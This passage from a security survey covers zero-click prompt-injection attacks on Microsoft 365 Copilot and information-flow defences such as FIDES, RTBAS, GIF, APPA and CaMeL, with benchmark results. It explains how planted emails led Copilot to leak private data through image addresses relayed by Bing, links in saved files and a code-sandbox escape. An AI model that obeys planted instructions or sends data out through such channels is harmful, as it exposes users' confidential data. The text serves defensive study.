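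SearchLeak needed all three weaknesses: the link that became an instruction, the late sanitising and the fetch by Bing. Fixing any one of them would stop the attack, so a successful fix does not show that the other two are gone. Varonis reports that Microsoft patched the attack but does not say which weaknesses Microsoft fixed.

Varonis disclosed another attack, CoSnitch, in August 2026, this time on Copilot Personal. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the researchers worked out the attack by questioning Copilot about itself, and got past its guardrails with malicious links and text planted in its memory. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers.

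### ReLeak's three exits

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the new name of the team that found EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, all three began with an email that the employee never opened but that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

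One attack put private data into an image address and used Bing to pass it on. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the disclosure, says SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click. Microsoft repaired SearchLeak in early June, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, so some route through Bing was still usable, or usable again, weeks after the repair.

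Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to the company's file storage. The planted instructions made Copilot save a document containing a link with private data in the address. Microsoft's servers then requested the link while processing the saved file in the background. Antipov reports that this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. A browser allowlist does not prevent this, because no browser makes the request. A check on Copilot's chat answer would also miss the data unless it covered the file.

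The remaining attack went through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) had disclosed a different escape in August, which started from a malicious document. The code interpreter is also available to agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

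Faisal reports that Microsoft repaired the sandbox on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Antipov gives the same dates, as does AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which relays reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer. The sandbox repair took four to seven weeks from Cato's report, and the Bing repair took at least twelve weeks.

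| Attack and public identifier | Entry path | Exit path | Control in place | Finder | Severity score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | Email | Image address, passed on by Teams | Injection classifier, link and image filter, browser allowlist | Aim Labs | 9.3 | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824 | Link parameter | Image address, passed on by Bing | Output sanitiser, browser allowlist | Varonis | 6.5 or 7.5 | Early June 2026 |
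| CoSnitch, CVE-2026-24301 | Malicious link and stored memory | – | Guardrails | Varonis | – | By 19 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124115 | Email | Image address, passed on by Bing | Injection protections | Cato AI Labs | None confirmed by 3 December | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, CVE-2026-124132 | Email | Link in a saved file, requested by Microsoft's servers | Injection protections | Cato AI Labs | None confirmed by 3 December | 11 November 2026 |
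| ReLeak, CVE-2026-78501 | Email | Direct connection from the code sandbox | Injection protections, network isolation | Cato AI Labs | 8.6, revised from 7.4 | 17 September 2026 |

### Why the severity scores differ

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. EchoLeak's 9.3 appears in servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)*, a reference page on the attack. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports two scores for SearchLeak. Microsoft gave it 6.5 (medium) because the victim has to click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high) because it assumed the victim doesn't have to do anything.

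That single judgement is enough to account for the gap. Consider a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account or special conditions, and that exposes a great deal of confidential data without altering anything. Version 3.1 of CVSS adds a number for impact to a number for ease of exploitation and rounds the total up to one decimal place:

- impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60
- ease of exploitation = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × u ≈ 4.57 × u

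If the victim has to take part, the factor u is 0.62 and the total is about 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5. If not, u is 0.85 and the total is about 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. Varonis' own description of the attack includes a click, so Microsoft's figure fits better. The formula has an extra multiplier for flaws whose effects reach beyond the vulnerable component, and for these the same change in u raises the score from 7.4 to 8.6. Those are the original and revised scores for ReLeak's sandbox flaw, so a changed judgment about whether the victim has to take part may explain that revision too.

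Varonis also reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical". This is compatible with a medium CVSS score because Microsoft assigns its own severity labels separately. For example, STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists a different Copilot flaw with a medium score of 5.3 and a Microsoft severity of "Critical". TechRadar reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak 10 out of 10, which matches neither CVSS score and may be a misreading of Varonis' phrase "max severity rating of critical".

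The scores in the table cannot show whether Copilot became safer between 2025 and 2026, because each score rates how bad one flaw could be for a victim, not how much of the product's outgoing traffic lacks a check.

### Real attacks and undiscovered gaps

None of those who found these flaws reports a real attack that used them. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers when it published EchoLeak, and Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed there were none. As of 3 December, Cato knew of no victims or real attacks using ReLeak. In its account of SearchLeak, Varonis does not say whether the flaw was used in real attacks.

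Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence than the finders', because Microsoft can examine its own servers' records and they can't. Customers would still find these thefts hard to spot. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak the browser contacted only Microsoft domains, and in ReLeak's file attack the request came from Microsoft's servers after the conversation had ended. An organisation that found nothing unusual in its own network logs could therefore not rule out an attack.

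Each disclosure proves that a gap existed in the version the researchers tested. We can't infer from disclosures how many gaps remain, because researchers publish the attacks that worked and rarely list every path they tried. A run of disclosures may simply mean that people are searching harder, rather than that the product is getting worse. Cato's researchers used AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next test, which makes searching less work. Those refusals count in Microsoft's favour, because they show that its defences stopped some of the attempts.

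### Closing exits one at a time

Faisal quotes Cato's researchers as saying that, a year after EchoLeak, "too little progress has been made" on repairs. They think the underlying weakness is that Copilot cannot reliably distinguish outside content from legitimate instructions, and that each new ability, such as writing files or running code, gives data another way out. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* made a similar complaint in 2025, noting that researchers had disclosed this kind of attack on Copilot almost a year before EchoLeak. Cato and Varonis sell security products, and Ravia's article promotes Aim's guardrails, so these companies benefit when customers doubt Microsoft's protection. But the return of the Bing route supports their criticism.

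In July 2025, Microsoft's Security Response Center described the company's approach in a post, *How Microsoft Defends Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Microsoft expects some planted instructions to get past the model, so it uses several layers of defense. To prevent and detect injections, it marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request, a technique called Spotlighting, and runs a classifier called Prompt Shields. To limit the damage from injections that succeed, it uses fixed rules to block known ways of sending data out, applies permissions and sensitivity labels, and asks for the user's consent before some actions. The post also mentions FIDES, a research design that tracks labels through an agent.

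On this account, a classifier is expected to miss some emails, and the fixed rules should then stop the data from leaving. In these attacks the fixed rules failed too, because they are dependable only for the forms and routes they cover. In EchoLeak, the link filter removed links written one way but missed links written another way. Extra layers therefore add less protection than they would if their failures were random and independent. Three layers that each independently stopped 90% of attacks would let only one in a thousand through, but an attacker who finds a gap in a fixed rule can use it every time until Microsoft repairs it.

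Some of Microsoft's changes reach beyond a single exit. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began to strip images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. It also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. Reddy and Gujral would also have Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside email only when the user asks. That would remove the trifecta's second condition for most questions, and they argue that EchoLeak would then "fail by design".

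The stricter default would make Copilot less useful. A caseworker who asked about a client's rent would not see the landlord's latest email unless she asked for it. The ReLeak attacks all depended on Copilot reading an outside email alongside private data, so the setup that Cato tested in 2026 still allowed this. The stricter default would not have stopped SearchLeak, whose instructions reached Copilot as the employee's own question.

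## Labels on everything the agent reads in Microsoft's FIDES

Microsoft repaired each route in Copilot as researchers found it. FIDES, a design that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, instead labels everything an agent reads and checks the labels before each tool call. The check doesn't depend on how an attacker words an email or whether the model notices a planted instruction. It does depend on correct labels, and it protects only the exits where it runs.

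### The agent loop with labels

A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", as in Biba's scheme. The confidentiality part can be the set of people who may read the data. These sets are ordered in the opposite direction from the benefits office's categories, because a smaller set of readers is more restrictive. The join of two reader sets is therefore their intersection, so only people who may read both documents may read a summary of them.

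In its simplest form, the loop works as follows.

1. **Start.** The loop labels the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and public, unless the developer chooses other labels.
2. **Tool result.** When a tool returns data, the loop gives the result the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and whatever the tool read.
3. **Context.** The loop keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels of all messages so far.
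4. **Next step.** If the model asks for a tool call, the call and its arguments take the context label, because anything in the context may have influenced them.
5. **Check.** A policy compares these labels with what the tool accepts. If they don't fit, the tool doesn't run.

FIDES comes with two basic policies. The integrity policy lets a consequential tool, such as one that sends money, run only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy lets a tool send data to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people allowed to read the data. This second policy doesn't stop a planted instruction from affecting which action the agent takes, but it limits the damage. An attacker could make the benefits assistant send a doctor's note to the medical assessor, who is already allowed to read it, but not to a stranger.

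A developer can require a message to satisfy both policies or at least one of them. Under the looser option, a message goes out if its recipients may read the data or if the context is trusted. Security researchers call this robust declassification, because a planted instruction cannot trigger a release. It relies on the assumption that any release from a trusted context is intentional. That assumption is unsafe for the benefits office, because an assistant that has read only the agency's own files has a trusted context but could still email a client's address to an outsider by mistake. To keep addresses inside the agency, the developer has to enforce the confidentiality policy on every message.

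### The emails from Priya and Marco

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post from June 2026, applies the reader rule to a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not authorised to see them yet. The agent reads both and drafts a reply to Marco. The reader sets are:

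- Priya's email: {Alex, Priya}
- Marco's email: {Alex, Marco}
- the draft: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not among the draft's readers, {Alex}, so the agent cannot send him the draft automatically. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the email's readers would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} and the draft's readers would be {Alex, Marco}, so the agent could send him the draft without asking.

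The draft's label depends on what the agent read, not on what it wrote. The rule stops the sales figures from reaching Marco in any wording, but it also stops a reply to him that says only "I'll get back to you on Monday". A reply to Priya would need Alex's approval too, because the agent has read Marco's email. The reader sets may also be out of date. FIDES works them out from an email's sender and recipients, so they would leave Marco out even if Priya had since forwarded him the figures.

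### Hiding results in variables

In the simple loop, one outside web page makes the context untrusted and blocks every consequential tool for the rest of the run. FIDES avoids some of this blocking by hiding some data from the main model. When part of a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores that part in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, so the context label doesn't change. The model can use the name in a later tool call, and FIDES substitutes the stored text and its label before checking the call.

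Suppose a caseworker asks the benefits assistant to forward a landlord's latest email to her supervisor. FIDES stores the email in a variable, and the assistant calls the email tool with the supervisor's address and the variable's name. The choice of tool and recipient stays trusted because the main model has not read the landlord's words. A policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted message text.

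If the caseworker wants a summary instead, the main model can pass the variable to a separate model that has no tools, and the summary goes into another variable. A planted instruction could still make the summary empty or false, but it could not make the separate model call a tool. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the subject of the next section, separates the plan from the data more thoroughly.

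Some tasks can't work this way because the next step depends on what the email says. The main model can then ask the separate model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the landlord wants a meeting, and read the answer. FIDES adds the type of answer to the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy may accept it where it would reject free text, though whoever wrote the email can still influence that bit.

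The labels also don't add up the information revealed by repeated answers, because joining two yes-or-no types gives another yes-or-no type. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ cases, about a million, which is enough to single out one address in a large city. Limiting the number of questions would require a record of the whole run, which the loop could keep.

### The security theorem and its limits

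The theorem for the simple loop concerns a property called explicit secrecy. Let d be all the data that the tools can read and write, with each item marked public or secret. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if the two versions agree on every public item. Take a run that starts from d₁, and let g be the combined effect of its steps on the data. Explicit secrecy requires

g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ ≈ d₂.

In other words, replaying the same steps on data with different secrets must leave the same public data. Noninterference is stricter because it also prohibits the secrets from affecting which steps the agent takes. To guarantee noninterference, the loop would have to stop using any tool that may write public data once it had used one that may read secrets. FIDES's designers judged that too restrictive for practical use.

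The weaker property does not block implicit flows. If the benefits assistant opens a certain internal form only for clients at a protected address, anyone who sees the list of tool calls, such as the monitoring company that stores the assistant's logs, can tell which clients are in hiding.

The formal definition, explicit secrecy, is also narrower than the mechanism. It treats the arguments the model writes as part of the step, so a replay reuses them. If the model reads "14 Mill Lane" in a file and types it into an email, the replay sends the same text even if the file's contents change, so the email doesn't violate the definition. The confidentiality policy would still block that email because its text has the context label.

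The theorem assumes a model that always gives the same output for the same input. In practice, the protection also depends on correct labels and on tools that read and write only what their descriptions state. Coverage varies by path:

| Path | Treatment in FIDES |
|---|---|
| Tool results | Labelled on arrival |
| Tool arguments | Checked before each call |
| Replies on the user's screen | Unchecked by default, though a developer can add a check |
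| Text sent to the model provider | Unchecked by default, though a developer can add a check |
| Choice and order of tool calls | Outside the theorem |
| Timing and size of messages | Outside the theorem |

### Rendered links as a public sink

The EchoLeak attack leaked data through an image in Copilot's reply. The basic FIDES loop would not have checked that reply, because it treats replies to the user as harmless. Microsoft suggests modelling a rendered link as a public channel, so that the browser's request counts as sending data to everyone, unless the link's host is on an approved list.

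Suppose the benefits assistant's reply draws on an outsider's email and on a client's file that only Amina may read, so the reply's reader set is {Amina}. The reply passes if it is shown as plain text on Amina's screen. If it contains an image from an unknown host, its recipients include everyone, which is not a subset of {Amina}, so the application must remove the image or ask Amina first.

The check covers the path only if it finds every link the browser will load, including the kind Microsoft's filter missed in EchoLeak. The approved list must also exclude forwarding services such as those in Teams and Bing.

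Policies for creating files also need to check the labels on the files' contents. In the FIDES tests, the policy checked whether the call to create a file was trusted but ignored those labels. That suited the simulated tools in the tests, but in Copilot it could have let a trusted call save a document with private data inside a link, which is how ReLeak's file attack got data out.

### Results on AgentDojo

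AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives an agent office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in simulated applications and plants instructions in the data it reads. The version used to test FIDES has 97 user tasks and 36 attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

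Those counts come from the researchers' own inspection. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still listed three successes against FIDES with checks, but some such cases were tool calls that the policy had blocked, and others were actions that the policy allows. FIDES also isn't designed to stop an attack that only changes the wording of a reply, for example by making the assistant praise a particular hotel.

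The researchers applied the untrusted label to every data field that an AgentDojo attack uses. The zero therefore shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often developers would get them right.

The cost appears in the share of tasks completed when there is no attack. These are the results with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
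|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES's task completion rate is about 16 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks, so hiding results recovers a good part of what the checks lose. The rate is still 23 points below the unprotected agent's. With GPT-4o, hiding results added only 8 points, partly because that model often confused variable names or made needless calls.

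Some of the remaining loss is deliberate. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the agent has to act on what it reads, for example by following payment instructions in a file. FIDES blocks many of these tasks because the text is untrusted. The tests left out fixed-answer questions, which might have let the agent complete a few of them.

AgentDojo has since become less useful for measuring security. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left it out of its tests because its attacks never succeeded against undefended frontier models. AgentDojo can still measure how much useful work a defence prevents.

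### What Microsoft released in 2026

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental, opt-in feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report instructing the agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then labels the agent's context private, and the comment tool accepts only public data. Depending on the settings, FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. The person can see which tool and label caused the stop, but Microsoft calls these approvals coarse.

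Developers have to label their data sources. If a tool has no label, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, according to the announcement. Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default for tool output, untrusted and public, and describes it as failing closed, but that is true only for integrity. If a developer at the benefits office forgot to label the tool that reads client files, FIDES would treat every address in them as public and let the agent send it anywhere.

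The June post describes a further trial in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs in a text terminal. Users must turn on label tracking, which doesn't yet cover every tool. The only server it covers so far is GitHub's, which connects agents to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. This server can now label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private repositories as private and trusted. Text that an employee pastes from an outside email into a private repository would therefore count as trusted.

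Microsoft also published a gateway that adds labels to other MCP servers. For each tool, someone must describe the output's structure, write a function that passes labels on and choose a policy. The company intends to add finer labels and models that can take the policies into account when planning, and it wants the MCP community to adopt a standard for labels. Neither post reports that FIDES protects Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that the ReLeak attacks targeted later that year.

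### Label creep in a simulated team of agents

Microsoft lists label creep among FIDES's limitations. Once an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run is treated as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report. The problem can get worse when several agents work together, because they pass labels to one another.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, asked how far a better arrangement of agents could reduce label creep. Their team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison simulated the spread of labels without using a language model. They generated 1,000 random tasks, each a graph of 20 tool calls in which some calls need the results of others. They divided each task's calls among the agents at random and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that receives sensitive data stays sensitive,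 and nothing in the simulation can lower a label. (Labels that must follow data from one task to the next are a matter for the section on agent memory.)

The simulation compared ten networks. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other directly. In a star, all messages pass through a central coordinator, and in a hierarchy they pass through managers. A ring links each agent to two neighbours. Five more networks had random links. The tenth was an ideal network, redrawn for each task to have exactly the direct links the task needs.

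Gregory and colleagues measured utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduce sensitive data or run in a sensitive context. Excess loss is a network's loss minus the ideal network's loss on the same task:

- loss = sensitive tool calls ÷ all tool calls
- excess loss = loss − loss in the ideal network

With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the excess was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh matched the ideal. Suppose the benefits office used a star, and the agent that reads client files sent an address through the coordinator to the letter-writing agent. The coordinator would then count as sensitive, and if it later passed on the town hall's opening hours, they would get the same label as the address, although they have nothing to do with the client.

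Across the nine fixed networks, utility loss had a rank correlation of −0.96 with density, the share of possible direct links that exist. Denser networks lost less, plausibly because fewer messages passed through intermediaries. Loss also rose with the average distance between agents, with a correlation of 0.87, which fits that explanation. Both correlations call for caution because they cover only nine networks and each random network was a single draw. The one generated with a 30% chance of each link happened to be denser than the one generated with a 50% chance.

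Someone has to monitor every direct link between agents, and a mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links. Going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number of links from 10 to 190 in a mesh, but only from 5 to 20 in a star. Adding agents did reduce utility loss, because each agent's separate context keeps some labels apart. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents reduced it further.

Even the ideal network lost utility, so in this model no arrangement of agents removes label creep. The measure probably overstates the practical harm, because it counts every call in a sensitive context as a loss, including calls that a policy would allow. For example, opening a client's file counts as a loss even when that is the purpose of the task. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need safe ways to lower labels, and they plan to test real workloads next.

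### Showing the model only what it needs

Label creep comes from assuming that everything in the context influenced the next step. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces it by joining only the labels of relevant passages, which a screening program picks out before the main model acts. The system then removes from the context every passage whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. If the joined label violates a tool's policy, the system asks the user to confirm the call.

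In Microsoft's example, the screener might judge that a reply to Marco needs only Marco's email. The label is then {Alex, Marco}, and the system hides Priya's email because Marco may not read it. The main model writes the reply without the sales figures, and the reply can go out automatically. If the screener wrongly keeps Priya's email, the label becomes {Alex} and Alex has to confirm before the reply goes out. If it drops an email that the reply needed, the reply is less useful, but that email's text cannot leak through it.

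Because of the removal step, the screener doesn't have to be very accurate. One of the two screeners in RTBAS asks a second language model to judge relevance. The other uses a small network trained on attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. It was right in 81% of test cases. That accuracy would be too low for a filter that had to catch every leak, but most of this screener's mistakes only make the agent less convenient to use. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies, and task completion under attack fell by about 2%.

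RTBAS keeps the guarantee for explicit flows, since text that the main model never receives cannot appear in its output. But the screener reads everything, and which text it keeps can depend on a secret. If it kept Priya's email only when sales were bad, Marco could learn something about sales from whether his reply came immediately. The label on that reply would not record this leak, much as Denning's tracker missed a write that did not happen.

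The guarantee also depends on how developers label the output of tools. Zhong and colleagues describe a messaging tool that can handle private data and another that retrieves sent messages and labels them public. An agent could send itself a private message and read it back as public. FIDES would have the same gap if a developer labelled the second tool's output as public.

### Measuring influence in bits

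*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an input affected an output, rather than only whether it did. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. GIF estimates how the model's next-word probabilities would shift if the numbers for one passage changed slightly. A large shift means the output reveals a lot about the passage.

GIF expresses the result in bits by treating the model as a noisy communication line. If only one kind of change matters, the flow is

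½ log₂(1 + τa²),

where a is the output's sensitivity to the change and τ sets the size of the changes considered. If the output doesn't react, a is 0 and the flow is 0 bits. If τa² is 3, the flow is 1 bit, and if it is 15, the flow is 2 bits. When several independent kinds of change matter, their bits add up.

In one example, an employer's agent screens job applications and is told to require five years of experience with Python and machine learning. One CV shows two years of JavaScript and contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, which the agent follows. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted text, 27 to the employer's instructions and 16 to the rest. A policy could reject the recommendation because untrusted text influenced it most.

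In tests on three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, GIF flagged nearly all harmful flows. A small language model could review these flags and dismiss false alarms. Together, GIF and this reviewer matched or beat GPT-5.5 judging alone, at less than one-eightieth of the inference cost. Estimates from a small model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, which could help when a company doesn't publish its model's internals.

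This guarantee is weaker than a label join's. Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that, under certain smoothness conditions, GIF does not understate the true flow for sufficiently small changes around a given prompt. Swapping 14 Mill Lane for 9 Station Road is not a small change in that sense, so the proof does not establish noninterference between the two addresses. It also does not cover estimates carried over from another model.

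A policy based on GIF also needs a threshold, and one set to catch planted instructions could easily miss a small secret, such as whether a client has a protected address, which is a single bit. When a second model dismisses an alarm, whether data may leave depends on that model's judgement, and FIDES was designed to avoid that dependence.

### Recovering after a blocked call

APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues propose, keeps the cautious label join and changes what happens when the check blocks a call. In the simple FIDES loop a blocked agent may be stuck, because labels only become more restrictive as it reads more. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a label requirement blocks a call, no further reading can unblock it. APPA therefore looks for a remedy among those that the organisation has registered in advance:

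- **A single-use ruling.** A manager, a fixed rule or another model approves one exact call. The approval changes no labels and does not carry over to the next call.
- **A transformation.** An approved program produces a safer version of the data, for instance by removing names.
- **A label for unlabelled data.** An approved program assigns the missing label, within a preset limit.
- **A disposable branch.** A temporary copy of the agent reads the risky material and returns only a short answer in a fixed format, so that the original agent's label need not change.

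Some calls are blocked because an earlier step is missing, and completing that step clears them.

The benefits assistant could use a branch to find a rent limit on the web. The branch starts with the assistant's current labels, so the assistant can't use it to remove them. The branch reads the page, including any planted instructions, but may return only a whole number between 0 and 5,000, and the assistant discards everything else. The page could still supply a false number, and the organisation has to decide whether to treat that number as trusted.

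APPA also checks a call against the data the call will read. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. Before the call runs, APPA adds the ledger's declared label and blocks the call if the recipient is not allowed to see the ledger. A check that used only the existing labels would let the call through, because the agent has not yet read anything confidential.

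Kravchenko and colleagues ran APPA on 24 security tasks and 20 longer office tasks with three recent models. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, though these runs repeat the same 44 tasks, so they are not independent. The agents completed 64% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model, the prompts and the benchmark. On the office tasks, one model completed 88% with all remedies available, 56.5% without branches and 35% when APPA no longer suggested remedies.

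Two FIDES configurations that the researchers built for comparison let through between 26% and 35% of attacks on the office tasks. The configurations' policies left out rules that the tasks tested, such as those on exact recipients and the order of steps, so these rates aren't a fair measure of FIDES in general. On the security tasks, one configuration did not check what passed from the agent's memory to the user, and 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded when the prompts encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions.

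APPA guarantees that no call breaks a release rule unless that exact call has been approved, and it records the approval. An attacker who controls everything the model reads cannot forge an approval or widen what an approver may allow. Kravchenko and colleagues state that this is not noninterference, since approved exceptions do release information. The protection therefore depends on the approvers' decisions. If the benefits office let another language model approve outgoing addresses, that model could approve a wrong one, and APPA would record the release and send the email.

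## Separating the plan from the data in Google DeepMind's CaMeL

In FIDES, the model that chooses the next action still reads some of what the tools return, so the system has to check each call against everything the model has read. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, has a model write the whole plan as a program before any outside data arrives. Text in an email can then change the values the program handles, but it can't add a step. Secrets can still leak through branches, errors and timing, and a later formal analysis found flows that CaMeL's tracking misses.

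### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which FIDES also uses when it hides text in variables and has a separate model read them. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) distinguished the privileged model, which takes the user's request and uses tools, from the quarantined model, which reads untrusted text.

The pattern doesn't protect the values that the quarantined model returns. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, relays an example from the CaMeL paper in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. Planted text in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then follows the plan correctly but sends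 the document to the attacker.

To catch this, CaMeL adds an interpreter, a program that runs the plan one line at a time. The privileged model writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their sources and restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy without using a language model.

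Suppose Amina, the caseworker at the benefits office, asks the assistant to find the landlord's email address in the latest email and send him client 12's rent. The privileged model might write this program, adapted from one of Willison's examples:

| Line | Where the value came from | Who may read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `email = get_last_email()` | Outside sender | Amina and the sender | Runs, because reading mail is always allowed |
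| `to = ask_quarantined("Find the landlord's address", email)` | Outside sender | Amina and the sender | Runs, because the quarantined model has no tools |
| `rent = get_rent("client 12")` | Client database | Agency staff | Runs, because Amina may open the file |
| `send_email(to, "Rent", rent)` | Recipient from outside, text from the database | Agency staff, for the text | Stops |

The last line fails because the recipient came from an outside email and because the landlord isn't among the people who may read the rent. CaMeL can ask Amina to approve the message. If the office had listed the landlord's address as trusted, the recipient would pass, but the restriction on the rent would still apply.

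The design also limits what the model provider receives. The privileged model sees only Amina's request, and the rent passes from the database to the email tool without going through either model. The quarantined model's task is easier than the privileged model's, so the CaMeL paper suggests that a smaller model on the user's own machine could do it. The landlord's email would then not go to an outside provider either.

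### What the fixed plan guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity. The choice and order of tool calls must follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. Untrusted data may select one of the program's branches but can't create a new one. In the example above, nothing in the landlord's email could make the assistant delete a file, because the program contains no step that deletes files.

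The guarantee is weaker when the program allows almost anything. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on a task that told it to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could match each instruction in the file to a tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the actions. With CaMeL's policies switched off, two attacks succeeded this way.

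Even a narrower program can contain a harmful branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses the term "branch steering" for attacks that lead the agent into such a branch. In its example, a fake button tricks the agent into taking a dangerous path that its plan already allowed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence called COBRA, which sets limits for each branch in advance and checks the agent's web requests and tool calls against them. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases across four benchmarks.

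An attacker may not need to influence a branch. If Amina asks for a summary of the landlord's email and the email gives a false rent, the assistant will carry out the right steps and report the false figure. The tags record that the figure came from outside, but not whether it is true.

### Results on AgentDojo

In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (July 2025), Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, but they do not state which version of the CaMeL paper the figure came from. Garby and colleagues cite the 2026 conference version, in which two attacks succeeded. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's designers say they do not aim to stop this kind of attack. In the other attack, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which AgentDojo's scoring counted as a success for the attacker.

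Garby and colleagues' reruns show the policies' drawbacks. They used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and nine attacks, and repeated each task three times. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the last column includes only completed runs.

| Policies | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
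| On | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error on the completion rates exceed 20 percentage points. Garby and colleagues say the rate is lower with policies on because the restrictions are so strict that they make many tasks impossible. The reruns cover only one of AgentDojo's four settings, so they don't contradict the 67% figure.

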